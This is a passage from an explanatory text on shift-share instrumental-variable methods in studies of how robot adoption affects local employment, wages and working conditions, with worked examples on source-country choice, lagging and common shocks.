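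Cov(Z, e) = g₁ × Cov(s₁, e) + g₂ × Cov(s₂, e).

If each share is unrelated to e, both terms are zero and the instrument is valid whatever the shifts are. This means that regions with many workers in an industry and regions with few would have followed parallel trends without the technology.

This assumption is easiest to defend when the shares measure exposure to one thing. In a study of immigration by David Card, for example, each share is the fraction of a city's population that immigrated from a given country, which helps predict where new arrivals from that country will settle. Even these shares can violate the assumption, because cities may have attracted earlier immigrants for reasons that still affect wages.

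Industry employment shares are much less specific. A region's share of car workers measures its exposure to robots, but also to fuel prices, trade agreements and anything else that affects carmaking. Suppose fuel prices change local employment by v × s, where s is the car share. Then e contains v × s, and its covariance with s includes v × Var(s), which is not zero. This would be true even if regions had received their industries at random.

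Borusyak and colleagues conclude in their practical guide that exogenous shares are not a plausible justification for either the China study or "Robots and Jobs". They point out that, under that justification, the two studies use essentially the same instruments for different treatments. If the share of workers in furniture-making affects local jobs only through Chinese imports, it cannot also affect them only through robots.

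The alternative is to let the shares be related to e and require the shifts to be as good as random. Borusyak and colleagues show what this means by adding up the same numbers in a different order. With regions weighted by employment,

sum over regions of (weight × Z × e) = sum over industries of (industry size × shift × ē).

For each industry, ē is the average of e across regions, giving more weight to regions where more people work in that industry. The instrument is valid if the shifts are uncorrelated with ē across industries, weighting each industry by its size.

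Take four industries of equal size. Robot adoption rises by 8 per thousand workers in cars and plastics and by nothing in textiles and paper. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to robots, ē is −0.6 for cars and textiles and +0.6 for plastics and paper. A region's car share now predicts job losses that robots did not cause, so the shares are not exogenous. But the instrument is still valid, because the errors cancel:

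8 × (−0.6) + 8 × 0.6 + 0 × (−0.6) + 0 × 0.6 = 0.

If ē were instead −0.6 for cars and plastics and +0.6 for textiles and paper, the sum would be −9.6. The estimate would then wrongly count job losses that would have happened anyway as an effect of robots. This could occur without any common cause, just because the industries that automated happened to be in regions with other problems.

The ideal experiment for this approach would randomly give some industries better robots than others. It would need many industries, because unrelated factors can be correlated by chance when there are only a few. The correlation between random shifts and an unrelated factor would typically differ from zero by about 0.24 with 19 equally important industries, and by about 0.05 with the 397 industries in the China study.

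Foreign adoption instruments depend on the shifts being exogenous. If the shares were exogenous, a study could use American robot figures as the shifts and the instrument would still be valid. Economists use European figures because they think conditions in the United States have influenced American adoption, which is a concern about the shifts. Park (2025), in *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science*, interprets instruments built from other countries' imports in the same way.

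The shifts need only be as good as random among similar industries, provided the regression controls for the differences between groups of industries. Manufacturing is the most important group, because robots and Chinese imports both affected factories far more than services, and factory employment was falling for other reasons too.

Borusyak and colleagues added such controls to the China study. They controlled for each region's share of manufacturing employment, measured at the same date as the shares in the instrument, and allowed its effect to differ between the 1990s and the 2000s. This reduced the estimated fall in manufacturing employment per $1,000 of imports from 0.60 to 0.27 percentage points. Chinese imports grew faster in the 2000s and American manufacturing also declined faster, and the original estimate included that faster decline as an effect of the imports.

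"Robots and Jobs" also controls for local manufacturing, so its estimate relies on more than a comparison of factory towns with other places. It still requires that, among broadly similar industries, those that automated fastest in Europe were not already heading for unusual gains or losses in the United States. This is a weaker requirement than exogenous shares, because other industry shocks bias the estimate only if they are correlated with robot adoption. But with only 19 industries, some could be correlated by chance. Borusyak and colleagues advise against relying on shifts when there are too few. That approach suits foreign robot adoption best in principle, but the data for it are limited.

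A finding can depend on the choice of approach. Park re-examined a study that used this kind of instrument to estimate how Chinese imports affected elections in Europe. He found that the shifts needed a further transformation before the argument from shifts could apply, and that the results were no longer statistically significant with the correct procedures.

### Whose effect the instrument estimates

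The calculations above assume that a robot has the same effect everywhere. If effects differ, even a valid instrument gives only a weighted average of them, with more weight on some industries and regions than others.

Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024) derive the weights in the online appendix to their practical guide. If the shifts are as good as random and unrelated to one another, the effect in a particular industry and region receives a weight proportional to

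(response of local adoption to the shift) × (industry's local employment share)² × (variance of the shift).

Because the formula squares the share, specialised regions get much more weight. Suppose carmaking employs 20% of workers in one region and 5% in another, and the regions are otherwise alike. The first region's share is four times as large, so its weight is 16 times as large. If adoption changes employment by −0.6 in the first region and −0.2 in the second, the instrumental-variable estimate is about −0.58, while the simple average is −0.40. Industries concentrated in a few places, such as carmaking, also get more weight than evenly spread industries of the same national size.

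How strongly local adoption responds to better technology matters just as much. The estimate gives a large weight to industries that buy robots whenever the technology improves and none to those that buy them only when local workers are scarce. The instrument therefore estimates the effect of adoption in industries and regions that follow world technology. Robots that firms buy to replace retiring workers may affect employment quite differently, since they may fill jobs that would otherwise have stayed vacant.

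This interpretation also requires monotonicity, meaning that foreign progress never reduces adoption at home. This condition could fail if better robots led firms to move production to automated plants abroad instead of automating at home. Those firms' industries would then have negative weights. Borusyak and colleagues note that negative weights can also arise when a study relies on parallel trends instead of as-good-as-random shifts.

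With negative weights, the estimate can fall outside the range of the true effects. If robot adoption changes employment by −0.2 in one region and −0.6 in another, and the weights are 1.5 and −0.5, the estimate is 1.5 × (−0.2) − 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0, even though adoption reduced employment in both regions.

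## What counts as an economically distant country, and what distance costs

Common shocks and cross-border spillovers are both more likely between countries with close economic ties, so researchers have a reason to prefer source countries that are economically distant from the home country, meaning those with weak links to it through trade, supply chains, ownership, finance and policy. The table gives a possible measure of each link and an example of how the link could undermine the instrument.

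| Link | Possible measure | How it could undermine the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | Trade between the two countries in an industry, relative to the home industry's output | Robots make foreign goods cheaper, and home plants lose sales |
| Supply chains | Share of the value of a home industry's output that comes from the source country | Automated foreign suppliers sell cheaper parts, and home plants expand |
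| Ownership | Share of a home industry's workers employed by companies from the source country, and the reverse | One head office decides on robots and jobs in both countries |
| Finance | Lending and investment between the two countries, relative to the home economy | A banking crisis cuts investment and hiring in both countries |
| Policy | Membership of the same single market, currency or customs union | One new rule changes adoption and jobs in both countries |

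Trade figures by industry are more useful here than national totals because robot instruments depend heavily on a few industries. Two countries may trade little overall but a lot in car parts.

Simpler indicators of economic distance can be misleading. China is far from the United States, but the China shock showed that Chinese factories can strongly affect American ones. Switzerland is outside the EU, but most of its trade is with EU countries and treaties give it access to much of the single market. An income gap doesn't guarantee distance either, since German carmakers have plants and suppliers in Poland partly because wages are lower there. Even when two countries trade little with each other, their firms may compete in other markets. If robots make Korean cars cheaper, German carmakers can lose American customers even if Germany imports no Korean cars.

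### Why weak ties should help

The argument for a distant source country runs as follows:

1. Foreign robots can affect home workers directly only through some link, such as import competition or a shared employer. Weaker links mean smaller spillovers.
2. Some shocks are regional. A new EU regulation affects factories across the EU but has little effect on factories in South Korea, so a source country outside the region shares fewer shocks with home.
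3. Factories in the distant country can buy much the same robots, so adoption there still predicts adoption at home.

The claim about prediction is the most likely to fail, because similar robots may spread through different industries in different countries. The argument also leaves out worldwide shocks, such as a fall in car sales everywhere. Using a distant source country does not protect against these.

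### What distance costs

The bias formula from the previous section shows the trade-off. Call the numerator leakage: the change in home employment that accompanies a one-unit rise in the instrument for reasons other than home adoption. Then

bias = leakage / first-stage effect.

Suppose a nearby source country has a leakage of 0.08, of which 0.02 comes from spillovers, 0.02 from regional shocks and 0.04 from worldwide shocks. If its first-stage effect is 0.8, the bias is 0.08 / 0.8 = 0.1. Using an unconnected country instead would remove the spillovers and regional shocks, halving the leakage to 0.04. But if that country's first-stage effect is only 0.2, the bias doubles to 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2. In this example, the unconnected country gives a smaller bias only if its first-stage effect is above 0.4.

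A weak first stage also makes the estimate less precise. The standard error is roughly that of the ordinary regression divided by the correlation between the instrument and home adoption. If the correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the standard error quadruples, and a researcher would need about 16 times as many regions to restore the original precision.

Even without any leakage, a weak instrument can bias the estimate and make the usual confidence intervals unreliable. In a limited sample, an instrument will correlate with some of the home shocks by chance, and this matters more when it only weakly predicts home technology exposure. If a study uses several source countries as separate instruments, the estimate keeps a share of the ordinary regression's bias equal to roughly one divided by the F-statistic, or about a tenth at the traditional threshold of 10.

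A useful source country therefore needs industries and production methods similar to those at home. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026), which also uses European adoption to predict American exposure, reports that carmaking took 81% of new American robots between 2004 and 2016. Data from a country that makes few cars would reveal little about the industry that took most of the robots. Australia closed its last car assembly plants in 2017, so it would be a poor source for later years.

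Even countries with large car industries can differ in how their robots are distributed across industries. By 2016, carmaking had more than half of all robots in Germany and the United States, but a much lower share in Italy, where the metal industry used about as many robots as carmaking did (Dottori 2020, *Robots and employment*).

### When the source country resembles some home countries more than others

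A poor match causes a different problem in studies that compare several home countries. Ciccone and Papaioannou (2022), in *Estimating Cross-Industry Cross-Country Interaction Models Using Benchmark Industry Characteristics*, examine studies that measure industry characteristics in one benchmark country, usually the United States, and apply the figures to every country. A well-known example uses each American industry's reliance on outside finance to test whether industries that rely on it more grow faster in countries with better financial systems.

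American figures are an imperfect substitute for those of other countries, as economists had long known. Ciccone and Papaioannou show that this only pushes estimates towards zero if the American benchmark is an equally poor match for every country. If it resembles some countries more than others, the estimated difference between countries can be too large, or can appear where none exists. Economists had usually assumed that estimates could only be pushed towards zero, which would make their findings conservative.

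The same can happen with robots. Suppose one more robot per thousand workers changes employment by −0.4 points in every country. Adoption in the source country has a correlation of 0.9 with adoption in one group of home countries and 0.3 with adoption in another, and adoption varies equally across industries everywhere. A regression of employment on foreign adoption then gives

0.9 × (−0.4) = −0.36 in the first group

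0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.12 in the second.

If the first group also has stronger unions, a researcher might conclude that unions make robots three times as harmful. Dividing each figure by that group's own first-stage effect, 0.9 or 0.3, recovers the effect of −0.4 in both groups, whereas dividing both by an average first-stage effect of 0.6 gives −0.6 and −0.2. Studies that compare countries should therefore estimate a separate first stage for each group.

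### South Korea as the source country for Europe

Antón, Fernández-Macías and Winter-Ebmer (2020), in *Does robotization affect job quality?*, explicitly use distance to justify their instrument, South Korean robot adoption. They study 80 regions in 12 EU countries between 1995 and 2005. South Korea was a world leader in robots, and they also argue that developments in its industries were unlikely to have much effect on European labour markets, given the size of its economy and its limited integration with the EU. They do not quantify this integration.

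The outcome is working conditions instead of employment or wages. The data come from the European Working Conditions Survey, which asks workers about matters such as deadlines, noise and training. Each region has three scores, based on the answers of private-sector employees in manufacturing, mining, utilities and construction. The scores cover work intensity, the physical environment, and skills and discretion, and they run from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better jobs.

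With the Korean instrument, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the work-intensity score by 5.2 points, about 0.8 of a standard deviation. Tight deadlines and time pressure accounted for more of this than dependence on the pace set by machines, colleagues or bosses. The share of workers reporting work-related stress rose by 9.2 percentage points, and the share reporting anxiety rose by 3.2. Antón and colleagues found no clear effect on the physical environment or on skills and discretion, although robots often take over heavy and repetitive tasks. They also found no effect on employment.

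The number of robots rose by about 1.3 per thousand workers over the decade, so the estimate implies a loss of nearly 7 points for a region with the average increase. Yet the average score rose slightly, from 55.5 in 1995 to 55.7 in 2005. The two findings are compatible because the estimate, like the one for American jobs, is a relative effect.

Antón and colleagues repeated the estimate with other source countries. Sweden was a European leader in robots but is an EU member, so using it as a source meant dropping it from the home countries. Australia and Switzerland are outside the EU, but only the two together gave a strong enough first stage. The table compares the estimated effects of one more robot per thousand workers on the work-intensity score.

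| Source country | Period | Effect (points) | Standard error | F-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1995–2005 | −5.2 | 1.6 | 65 |
| Sweden | 1995–2005 | −4.6 | 1.6 | 50 |
| Australia and Switzerland | 1995–2005 | −3.9 | 1.6 | 65 |
| South Korea | 2005–2015 | +7.1 | 6.5 | 15 |

For 1995–2005, using a distant country had very little downside. One more robot per thousand workers in the Korean measure predicted 1.07 more in Europe, and the first stage was slightly stronger with Korea than with Sweden. The three estimates are close given their standard errors, so spillovers and shocks within the EU probably did not drive the result. A worldwide shock could still have affected all three in the same way.

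The Korean instrument worked much less well after 2005. European regions differed less in how many robots they added, so there was less variation to predict, and the standard error rose fourfold. The estimate changed sign but is too imprecise to show whether robots made work more or less intense. The authors treat this period with caution because the financial crisis hit European regions very differently. South Korea was also becoming less economically distant because its free-trade agreement with the EU took effect in 2011.

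### Source countries with closer ties

Other robot studies have chosen source countries with much stronger links to the country being studied. Dottori's study of Italy covers 784 local labour markets between 1991 and 2016 and uses robot adoption in eight other European countries as its instrument. It finds no clear effect on total employment. One more robot per thousand workers lowered manufacturing employment by an estimated 2.2%, but the standard error is 1.6, so this could be chance.

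Dottori recognises that the exclusion restriction is less plausible for Italy's close partners, since some Italian workers make parts for foreign firms or compete with them. He gets similar results when he drops the euro-area countries. But this leaves Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom, all of which were in the EU's single market by 1994. Dropping the euro-area countries therefore reduces the source countries' monetary links with Italy more than their trade and supply-chain links.

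His first-stage results also show that close ties do not guarantee a good prediction. The table shows how much of the variation in robot exposure across Italian labour markets each country's adoption explains on its own.

| Euro-area country | Variation explained | Other country | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 76% | Sweden | 68% |
| France | 58% | Denmark | 56% |
| Spain | 55% | United Kingdom | 46% |
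| Germany | 51% | Norway | 37% |

Robot adoption in Germany predicts Italian exposure less well than adoption in Sweden or Denmark does, even though Germany has close commercial ties to Italy. The first stage depends on whether robots spread through the same industries at similar rates in both countries, and a distant country can meet that condition.

In *Pain or Anxiety?*, Liu, Luo and Seamans (2023) use adoption in Japan as their instrument for China. They cite Acemoglu and Restrepo's example but do not argue that Japan is distant from China. That would be hard to argue, because Japan is one of China's main trading partners, Japanese companies own many factories in China, and Japanese manufacturers supply many of its robots.

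Liu and colleagues find that manufacturing workers in areas with more robots reported less illness and injury but more mental stress. The first stage is very strong, with F-statistics between 145 and 1,259, but that isn't evidence against leakage through trade or ownership. With the instrument, the estimated fall in illness and injury more than doubled, while the fall in muscle pain disappeared.

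*The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (Bachmann, Gonschor and colleagues, 2023) covers 16 EU countries, including the United Kingdom, from 2000 to 2017. For each of the 11 western countries, the instrument is average robot exposure in the other ten. For the five eastern countries, it is the average across all 11. The paper calls this a "technology frontier" instrument, although the average includes Greece, which had almost no robots in the early 2000s. Averaging reduces the influence of events in any one country, but every source country belonged to the same single market as the home country.

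Bachmann and colleagues estimate that robots reduced job losses and slightly increased hiring, raising employment by 1–2% of the working-age population between 2004 and 2017. The effects were strongest in countries with moderate labour costs, such as Slovenia and Portugal, and weaker in Poland, Hungary and Slovakia, where labour was cheapest. The researchers suggest that a shortage of skilled workers limited the effects there. Another possibility, based on Ciccone and Papaioannou's argument, is that western adoption was a poorer match for these countries' industries.

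### Using connected countries on purpose

Unlike Antón and colleagues, DeStefano and Timmis (2021), in *Robots and Export Quality*, use an instrument whose relevance comes from the ties that a distant source country is meant to avoid. They study whether robots improve the quality of exports from 59 countries, and predict each industry's robot adoption from adoption among its foreign customers. They chose customers because earlier research had found that multinational companies pass knowledge to their suppliers and may encourage them to adopt new production methods.

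The paper uses trade links from 2000, the start of its data, so that later changes in trade cannot affect the choice of customers. It also leaves out customers in the exporter's own region of the world to avoid regional shocks. Using this instrument, the paper finds that robots raised export quality, mainly in developing countries.

Leaving out nearby customers does not remove the spillovers, however. DeStefano and Timmis explain that robots often need better inputs than other machines, because poor materials can interrupt a long production run. A customer that installs robots may therefore demand better parts, and its supplier may improve them without buying any robots. Researchers using the instrument would then attribute the improvement to the supplier's robots, even though the customer's robots caused it.

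### Feedback between countries

Betz, Cook and Hollenbach (2018), in *On the Use and Abuse of Spatial Instruments*, object to predicting a treatment in one place from the same treatment in other places. Political scientists often do this, for example by using democracy in a country's region as an instrument for its own level of democracy. This requires assuming that countries influence one another's democracy but not one another's economic growth or whatever else the study measures. Betz and colleagues doubt this in most cases. Their article *Spatial interdependence and instrumental variable models* shows that links between outcomes in different places bias the estimate even if the instrument is random.

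They also point out that influence between countries usually runs both ways. Suppose that

home adoption = a × foreign adoption + u

foreign adoption = a × home adoption + v,

where u and v are independent shocks at home and abroad, each with a variance of 1, and a is between 0 and 1. Solving the two equations gives

foreign adoption = (v + a × u) / (1 − a²).

The instrument now contains u, the home shock that it was supposed to exclude. If u has a covariance of c with the other causes of home employment, and v has none, the bias is

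[a × c / (1 − a²)] / [2a / (1 − a²)²] = c × (1 − a²) / 2.

When ties are weak, a is close to zero and the bias is about c / 2, compared with about c in the ordinary regression. Using foreign data therefore removes about half of the bias. Choosing a more distant country does not remove the rest, because the leakage and the first stage shrink together as a falls.

Betz and colleagues conclude that such instruments are rarely, if ever, valid. Sundquist (2021), in *How to Use Spatial Instruments*, replies that this goes too far. Adoption in two countries can also move together because both respond to the same outside cause, without either country influencing the other. Foreign adoption is then a proxy for that cause, which the researcher cannot observe. For robots, the cause would be progress in robotics.

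The reply applies only if the outside cause is the only unobserved influence the countries share. Sundquist therefore asks researchers to name that cause and give evidence that it exists and is unrelated to the outcome's other causes. This condition is hard to meet for robots, because factories in different countries also share markets. Betz and colleagues similarly note that a shock common to many countries is unlikely to affect the treatment but not the outcome.

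Feedback is a smaller problem if the home country has little influence on the others. Sundquist's example is a study of American military aid to Colombia that used changes in total American military aid as the source of variation. Colombia's share was too small to have much influence on the total. Denmark is in a similar position in the world market for robots. But China installed more than half of all new robots in 2025, so a boom in Chinese factories could raise robot prices or lead robot makers to expand, changing adoption even in countries that have few other ties to China.

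## What lagging the exposure does and does not achieve

Choosing a distant source country does not remove worldwide shocks, so researchers also use older data to separate the instrument from current events. A shift-share instrument has two ingredients, and either can come from an earlier date:

- Lagged shares: employment shares from an early base year × foreign adoption in the current period.
- Lagged adoption: employment shares from an early base year × foreign adoption several years before.

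Researchers lag the shares to exclude any adjustment that workers and firms have already made to the technology. They lag adoption to prevent a current shock from driving both the instrument and employment in the home country.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's instrument uses employment shares from 1970, which predate the shocks of the 1990s and 2000s, but its adoption figures are not lagged. A worldwide fall in car sales in 2001 could therefore still affect both the instrument and American jobs.

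### Old employment shares

Suppose two regions each had 20% of their workers in carmaking in 1990. Plants in one region then installed many robots and laid off workers, which cut carmaking's share of its workers to 12% by 2000. An instrument built from 2000 shares would assign lower exposure to the region with more robots, so robots would look harmless or even good for jobs. Shares from 1990 avoid this problem because nothing that happened later could affect them.

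A base year just before the technology arrives may still be too late. If apprentices avoid welding because they expect robots to take over the work, or a company puts its new plant elsewhere for the same reason, the shares change before anyone installs a robot. Shares from an earlier base year are less likely to reflect these expectations.

Older shares also help with long-lasting local shocks. A region booming in 1990 may have attracted car plants that year and still have been booming in 1995. Jaeger, Ruist and Stuhler (2018), in *Shift-Share Instruments and the Impact of Immigration*, report that immigration researchers use old settlement patterns for the same reason. But older shares weaken the first stage. A region that lost its steelworks between 1970 and 1990 has no steelworkers left for robots to replace, but its 1970 shares still give it high exposure to robots in steelmaking.

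Borusyak and colleagues argue that industry shares also measure exposure to trends other than automation. Measuring the shares at an early date does not solve this problem. Regions with many textile workers in 1970 were likely to lose factory jobs over the following decades with or without robots. Using even earlier shares does not help, because industries stay in the same places for decades.

Comparing each region with itself over several periods removes any decline that continues at a constant rate. Acemoglu and Restrepo's results hold when they allow each commuting zone its own linear trend. But a decline that speeds up when adoption does could still be mistaken for an effect of adoption, and American manufacturing may have declined in this way in the 2000s.

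### Why past adoption can still reflect present shocks

The case for lagging adoption starts from the fact that later events cannot cause earlier ones. Layoffs in Michigan in 2005, for example, cannot have caused Danish firms to buy robots in 2000. In *Lagged Explanatory Variables and the Estimation of Causal Effect*, Bellemare, Masaki and Pepinsky (2017) examined how often political scientists rely on this reasoning. They found 77 articles from 2014 in prominent journals that used lagged explanatory variables. In 54 of them, the authors either said they used lags to avoid bias from reverse causation or gave no reason.

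The reasoning has a hidden premise, which Bellemare and colleagues call "no dynamics among unobservables". The omitted causes of employment must not persist. If demand for cars was weak in 2000 and stayed weak until 2005, two paths connect past adoption with present jobs:

weak demand in 2000 → few robots in Denmark in 2000

weak demand in 2000 → weak demand in 2005 → layoffs in Michigan in 2005.

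Lagging the exposure rules out reverse causation, because layoffs in 2005 cannot have caused robot adoption in 2000. But Danish adoption in 2000 can still predict layoffs in Michigan that robots did not cause. Researchers cannot directly test the assumption that the exposure is unrelated to omitted causes of layoffs, because they would have to observe those causes, and if they could, they could control for them.

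Lagging the exposure protects only against later shocks that firms did not foresee. China, for example, joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 after years of public negotiations. A European manufacturer that expected more Chinese competition could have automated in the late 1990s, before the imports that cost American workers their jobs. Its early adoption would then be a response to the later shock.

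### Replacing adoption with its lag, or using the lag as an instrument

The simplest way to use a lag is to replace current adoption with past adoption in the regression. Reed (2015), in *On the Practice of Lagging Variables to Avoid Simultaneity*, shows that this does not remove the bias when adoption and the outcome affect each other, and that the usual significance tests become invalid.

Bellemare and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for omitted causes. They simulated data for 100 units over 50 periods and compared the lagged regression with an ordinary one that did not correct for the omitted cause. When that cause had a moderate effect on the explanatory variable, the lagged regression had larger typical errors than the ordinary one if more than half of the cause's value carried over from one period to the next. When the effect was four times as strong, the threshold fell to a quarter.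 Both regressions often produced a statistically significant estimate when the true effect was zero.

Reed suggests using the lag as an instrument for current adoption instead. This works only if past adoption has no direct effect on the present outcome. Wang and Bellemare (2019), in *Lagged Variables as Instruments*, found 21 articles that used lags as instruments in six leading economics journals between 2013 and 2018. In their simulations, such an instrument could be better or worse than an ordinary regression when past adoption affected the outcome only through current adoption. It was worse when past adoption also had a direct effect.

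These studies use a variable's own past values, whereas foreign exposure uses past values from another country. The foreign data already remove shocks that occur only at home, so the lag is needed for shocks common to both countries. Shocks that persist over time are a problem in both cases.

### When a lag reduces the bias

Lagging the exposure weakens the instrument's connection with current shocks, which reduces the bias, but it also weakens the first stage, which increases the bias. The net effect on bias depends on which connection weakens faster.

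Suppose a common shock keeps a fraction r of itself each year, and the covariance between foreign and home adoption falls to a fraction a of its previous value with each year of lag. After a lag of k years, the numerator of the bias formula is rᵏ times its original size and the denominator is aᵏ times its original size. Therefore

bias with the lag = bias without the lag × (r / a)ᵏ.

With r = 0.90, a = 0.95 and a lag of five years, the numerator falls to 59% and the denominator to 77%, so about three-quarters of the bias remains (0.59 / 0.77 ≈ 0.76). In the earlier example with a true effect of −0.5, the lag would move the instrumented estimate only from −0.34 to −0.38.

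| Shock kept each year (r) | Adoption link kept each year (a) | Lag (years) | First stage remaining | Bias multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 5 | 77% | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 5 | 77% | 0.76 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 10 | 60% | 0.58 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 5 | 77% | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 5 | 59% | 1.31 |

Lagging works very well against a shock that fades within a year or two, such as a strike or a brief fall in sales. It helps little against a slow-moving shock, and if r is larger than a, it makes the bias worse. With r = 0.90 and a = 0.95, halving the bias would take a lag of about 13 years. That is possible with robot data from the 1990s but not with statistics on AI adoption, most of which cover only a few years. Longer lags also reduce precision. When 60% of the first stage remains, the standard error is about two-thirds larger.

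Wang and Bellemare's formulas give the one-period version of this rule for a variable's own lag. They also show that r and a are not independent, because some of adoption's persistence comes from the persistence of its causes. In one example, half of adoption carries over to the next period through its own inertia, 90% of the omitted cause carries over, and the random shocks to both have the same variance. If the omitted cause affects adoption moderately, adoption's overall persistence is about 0.86 and the lag increases the bias by about 5%. If the effect is four times as strong, adoption's persistence rises to about 0.96 and the lag reduces the bias by about 6%. Strong persistence in adoption may therefore come from the shocks that the researcher wants to avoid.

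Whether a shock is persistent also depends on whether a study measures the level of employment or the change in it. Most studies of robots relate changes in employment to changes in adoption. A car plant that closes permanently in 1995 lowers employment in every later year, but it affects the change in employment only once. An industry that shrinks by 2% every year affects the change in every period. Gradual industrial decline is therefore harder to remove with a lag than a large, sudden loss.

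Lagging is more useful if the source country is several years ahead. If American factories typically adopt a robot five years after Danish ones, Danish adoption from five years earlier may predict American adoption just as well as current Danish adoption does. In that case lagging does not weaken the first stage, and with r = 0.90 the bias falls to 59% of its original size instead of 76%. Researchers can check this part of the argument by comparing first stages at different lags, although a persistent common shock could also make the first stage stronger.

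### Slow adjustment to earlier shocks

Even if nothing else affects the outcome, an instrument can mix the effect of new adoption with the continuing effects of earlier adoption. Jaeger and colleagues demonstrate this problem for immigration, where shift-share instruments are more common than in almost any other field. As in David Card's study, the shares reflect where earlier immigrants settled, and the shifts are new arrivals from each country.

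In their model, immigrants increase the number of workers in a city and wages fall at first. Firms then invest, because workers are cheap relative to machines and buildings, and wages recover over the following years. But immigrants from the same countries keep moving to the same cities. A city with many arrivals in the 1990s also had many in the 1980s, so its wages in the 1990s reflect both the new fall and the recovery from the old one:

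wage growth = b₁ × current inflow + b₂ × previous inflow + other causes,

where b₁ is negative and b₂ is positive. Using one instrument, Z, for the current inflow gives

b₁ + b₂ × Cov(Z, previous inflow) / Cov(Z, current inflow).

If Z predicts both inflows equally well and wages eventually recover in full, the estimate is zero, regardless of how large the initial fall was or how quickly wages recovered. Using older shares does not prevent this bias, because it comes from the response to earlier immigration, not from the reasons immigrants originally settled in a city.

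Jaeger and colleagues tested this with census data on 109 American metropolitan areas. The second column below gives the estimated percentage change in native workers' wages when immigrants equal to 1% of the local population arrive. The other columns give correlations across areas.

| Decade of arrival | Wage effect, one instrument | Instrument and its own value a decade earlier | Instrument and current inflow | Instrument and previous inflow |
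|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | −0.342 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 1980s | 0.398 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 1990s | −0.045 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 2000s | 0.017 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

From the 1980s onwards, the instrument predicted the previous decade's immigration better than the immigration it was supposed to predict. The 1970s were different because a change in immigration law had altered where immigrants came from. Canadians and Europeans made up 41% of arrivals in the 1960s but only 17% in the 1970s. The 1970s are also the only decade with a clearly negative estimate, as the model predicts.

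The proposed remedy is to include both the current and the previous inflow in the regression, each with its own instrument. Both instruments use the same shares, from before either inflow, but each uses the national arrivals of its own decade. For the 1970s, with shares from 1960, the estimated wage effect of new arrivals changes from −0.43 with one instrument to −0.90 with two. The previous decade's arrivals have an effect of +0.69, which suggests that wages later recovered most of the loss. When larger cities get more weight, however, the effect of new arrivals is −0.41 and no longer statistically significant.

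The remedy works only if the shifts change considerably between periods. If the same countries send immigrants in the same proportions, the two instruments are almost identical and no regression can separate the effects of current and earlier inflows. Jaeger and colleagues could reject this possibility only for the 1970s. The problem did not show up in the usual F-statistics, which for current inflows were 26 in the 1990s and 21 in the 2000s, well above the traditional threshold of 10. Studies with yearly data would also need to include more than one earlier inflow, each with its own instrument.

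Anticipation can make the bias larger. If firms expect the next decade's immigration to match the current decade's, they invest for both at once. In the model, this doubles the bias from the earlier inflow. The bias is largest just after immigration patterns change, when firms are responding to both unexpected arrivals and new expectations. This could explain why the estimate for the 1980s is the most positive, although Jaeger and colleagues are unsure how much firms and households act on such forecasts.

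### What slow adjustment means for robots

In a revised version of the paper, *Shift-Share Instruments and Dynamic Adjustments* (2018), Jaeger and colleagues argue that all shift-share instruments are vulnerable to this problem, and they include studies of robots in their list of work that uses such instruments. Local industry shares change slowly, so unless the shifts change suddenly, the instrument captures the part of adoption that repeats from one period to the next.

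The direction of the bias is less clear for robots than for immigration. Suppose one more robot per thousand workers lowers employment by 0.5 points at first, and employment recovers by 0.3 points in the next period. If the instrument predicts adoption equally well in both periods, the estimate is −0.2 points. If the losses instead grow by another 0.2 points, as laid-off workers spend less and local shops close, the estimate is −0.7. The wage and employment estimates in "Robots and Jobs" may be biased in opposite directions, because wages in the affected zones seem to have kept falling after 2007 while some of the lost employment came back. If the same happened after earlier waves of robots, the instrument would overstate the immediate effect on wages and understate the immediate effect on employment.

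This problem should affect their main estimates, which start in 1990, less than the ones that start in 2000, because most industries had few robots in the early 1990s and so had little earlier automation to adjust to. Carmaking is an exception, since it already used robots in the 1980s. A test for different employment trends before 1990 would not rule the problem out, because new losses and the recovery from old ones can cancel out.

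The two-instrument remedy would work for robots only if the ranking of industries by robot purchases changed between periods. As long as carmakers buy most of the robots, the instruments for the 1990s and the 2000s will be high in much the same places. Researchers can still estimate the combined effect of two decades of robots on those places, but they can't easily tell how much of it came from the newer robots.

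## Shocks that hit the same industries in many countries

Neither foreign data nor time lags remove the effect of a lasting change that hits the same industries everywhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo concede that such common shocks would compromise their strategy. Import competition or another new technology could lead an industry both to buy robots in Europe and to cut jobs in the United States.

The bias has the same sign as the covariance between the instrument and the other factors that affect employment. The estimate therefore overstates the harm robots do to jobs when a shock increases robot adoption and reduces employment, and understates it when a shock moves both in the same direction.

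### Four possible shocks to industries that use robots

Chinese competition is the most obvious such shock because it was so large. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that rising Chinese imports reduced local employment rates by about 1 percentage point, two and a half times the effect of robots. European factories faced the same competition. If threatened industries automated to cut costs, the estimated effect of robots would include jobs lost to imports. If those industries stopped investing instead, the heaviest job losses would occur where there were few robots, and the estimate would understate the harm from robots.

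A change in world demand, such as a boom in car sales, usually makes robots look less harmful to jobs. The output adjustment in "Robots and Jobs" removes little of this bias, because most industries had few robots in 1993. The direction of the bias is less clear for electronics. World demand soared, but much of the assembly work moved to Asia, so a growing market did not necessarily mean more American jobs.

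Computer-controlled machine tools, or any other technology that replaced workers in the same industries, would make robots look more harmful than they are.

Cheaper robots are part of the technical progress that the instrument is meant to capture, but cheaper capital goods of other kinds, such as trucks, presses and computers, are a rival explanation for changes in jobs. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, ordinary equipment makes workers more productive without taking over their tasks, so it raises the demand for labour. If cheap equipment and robots went to the same industries, robots would look less harmful to jobs than they are.

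### The correlations and controls in "Robots and Jobs"

Acemoglu and Restrepo checked whether the industries with the most European robot adoption were also the most affected by other changes. The table gives the correlations.

| Other industry characteristic | Within manufacturing | All 19 industries |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in imports from China | −0.39 | 0.15 |
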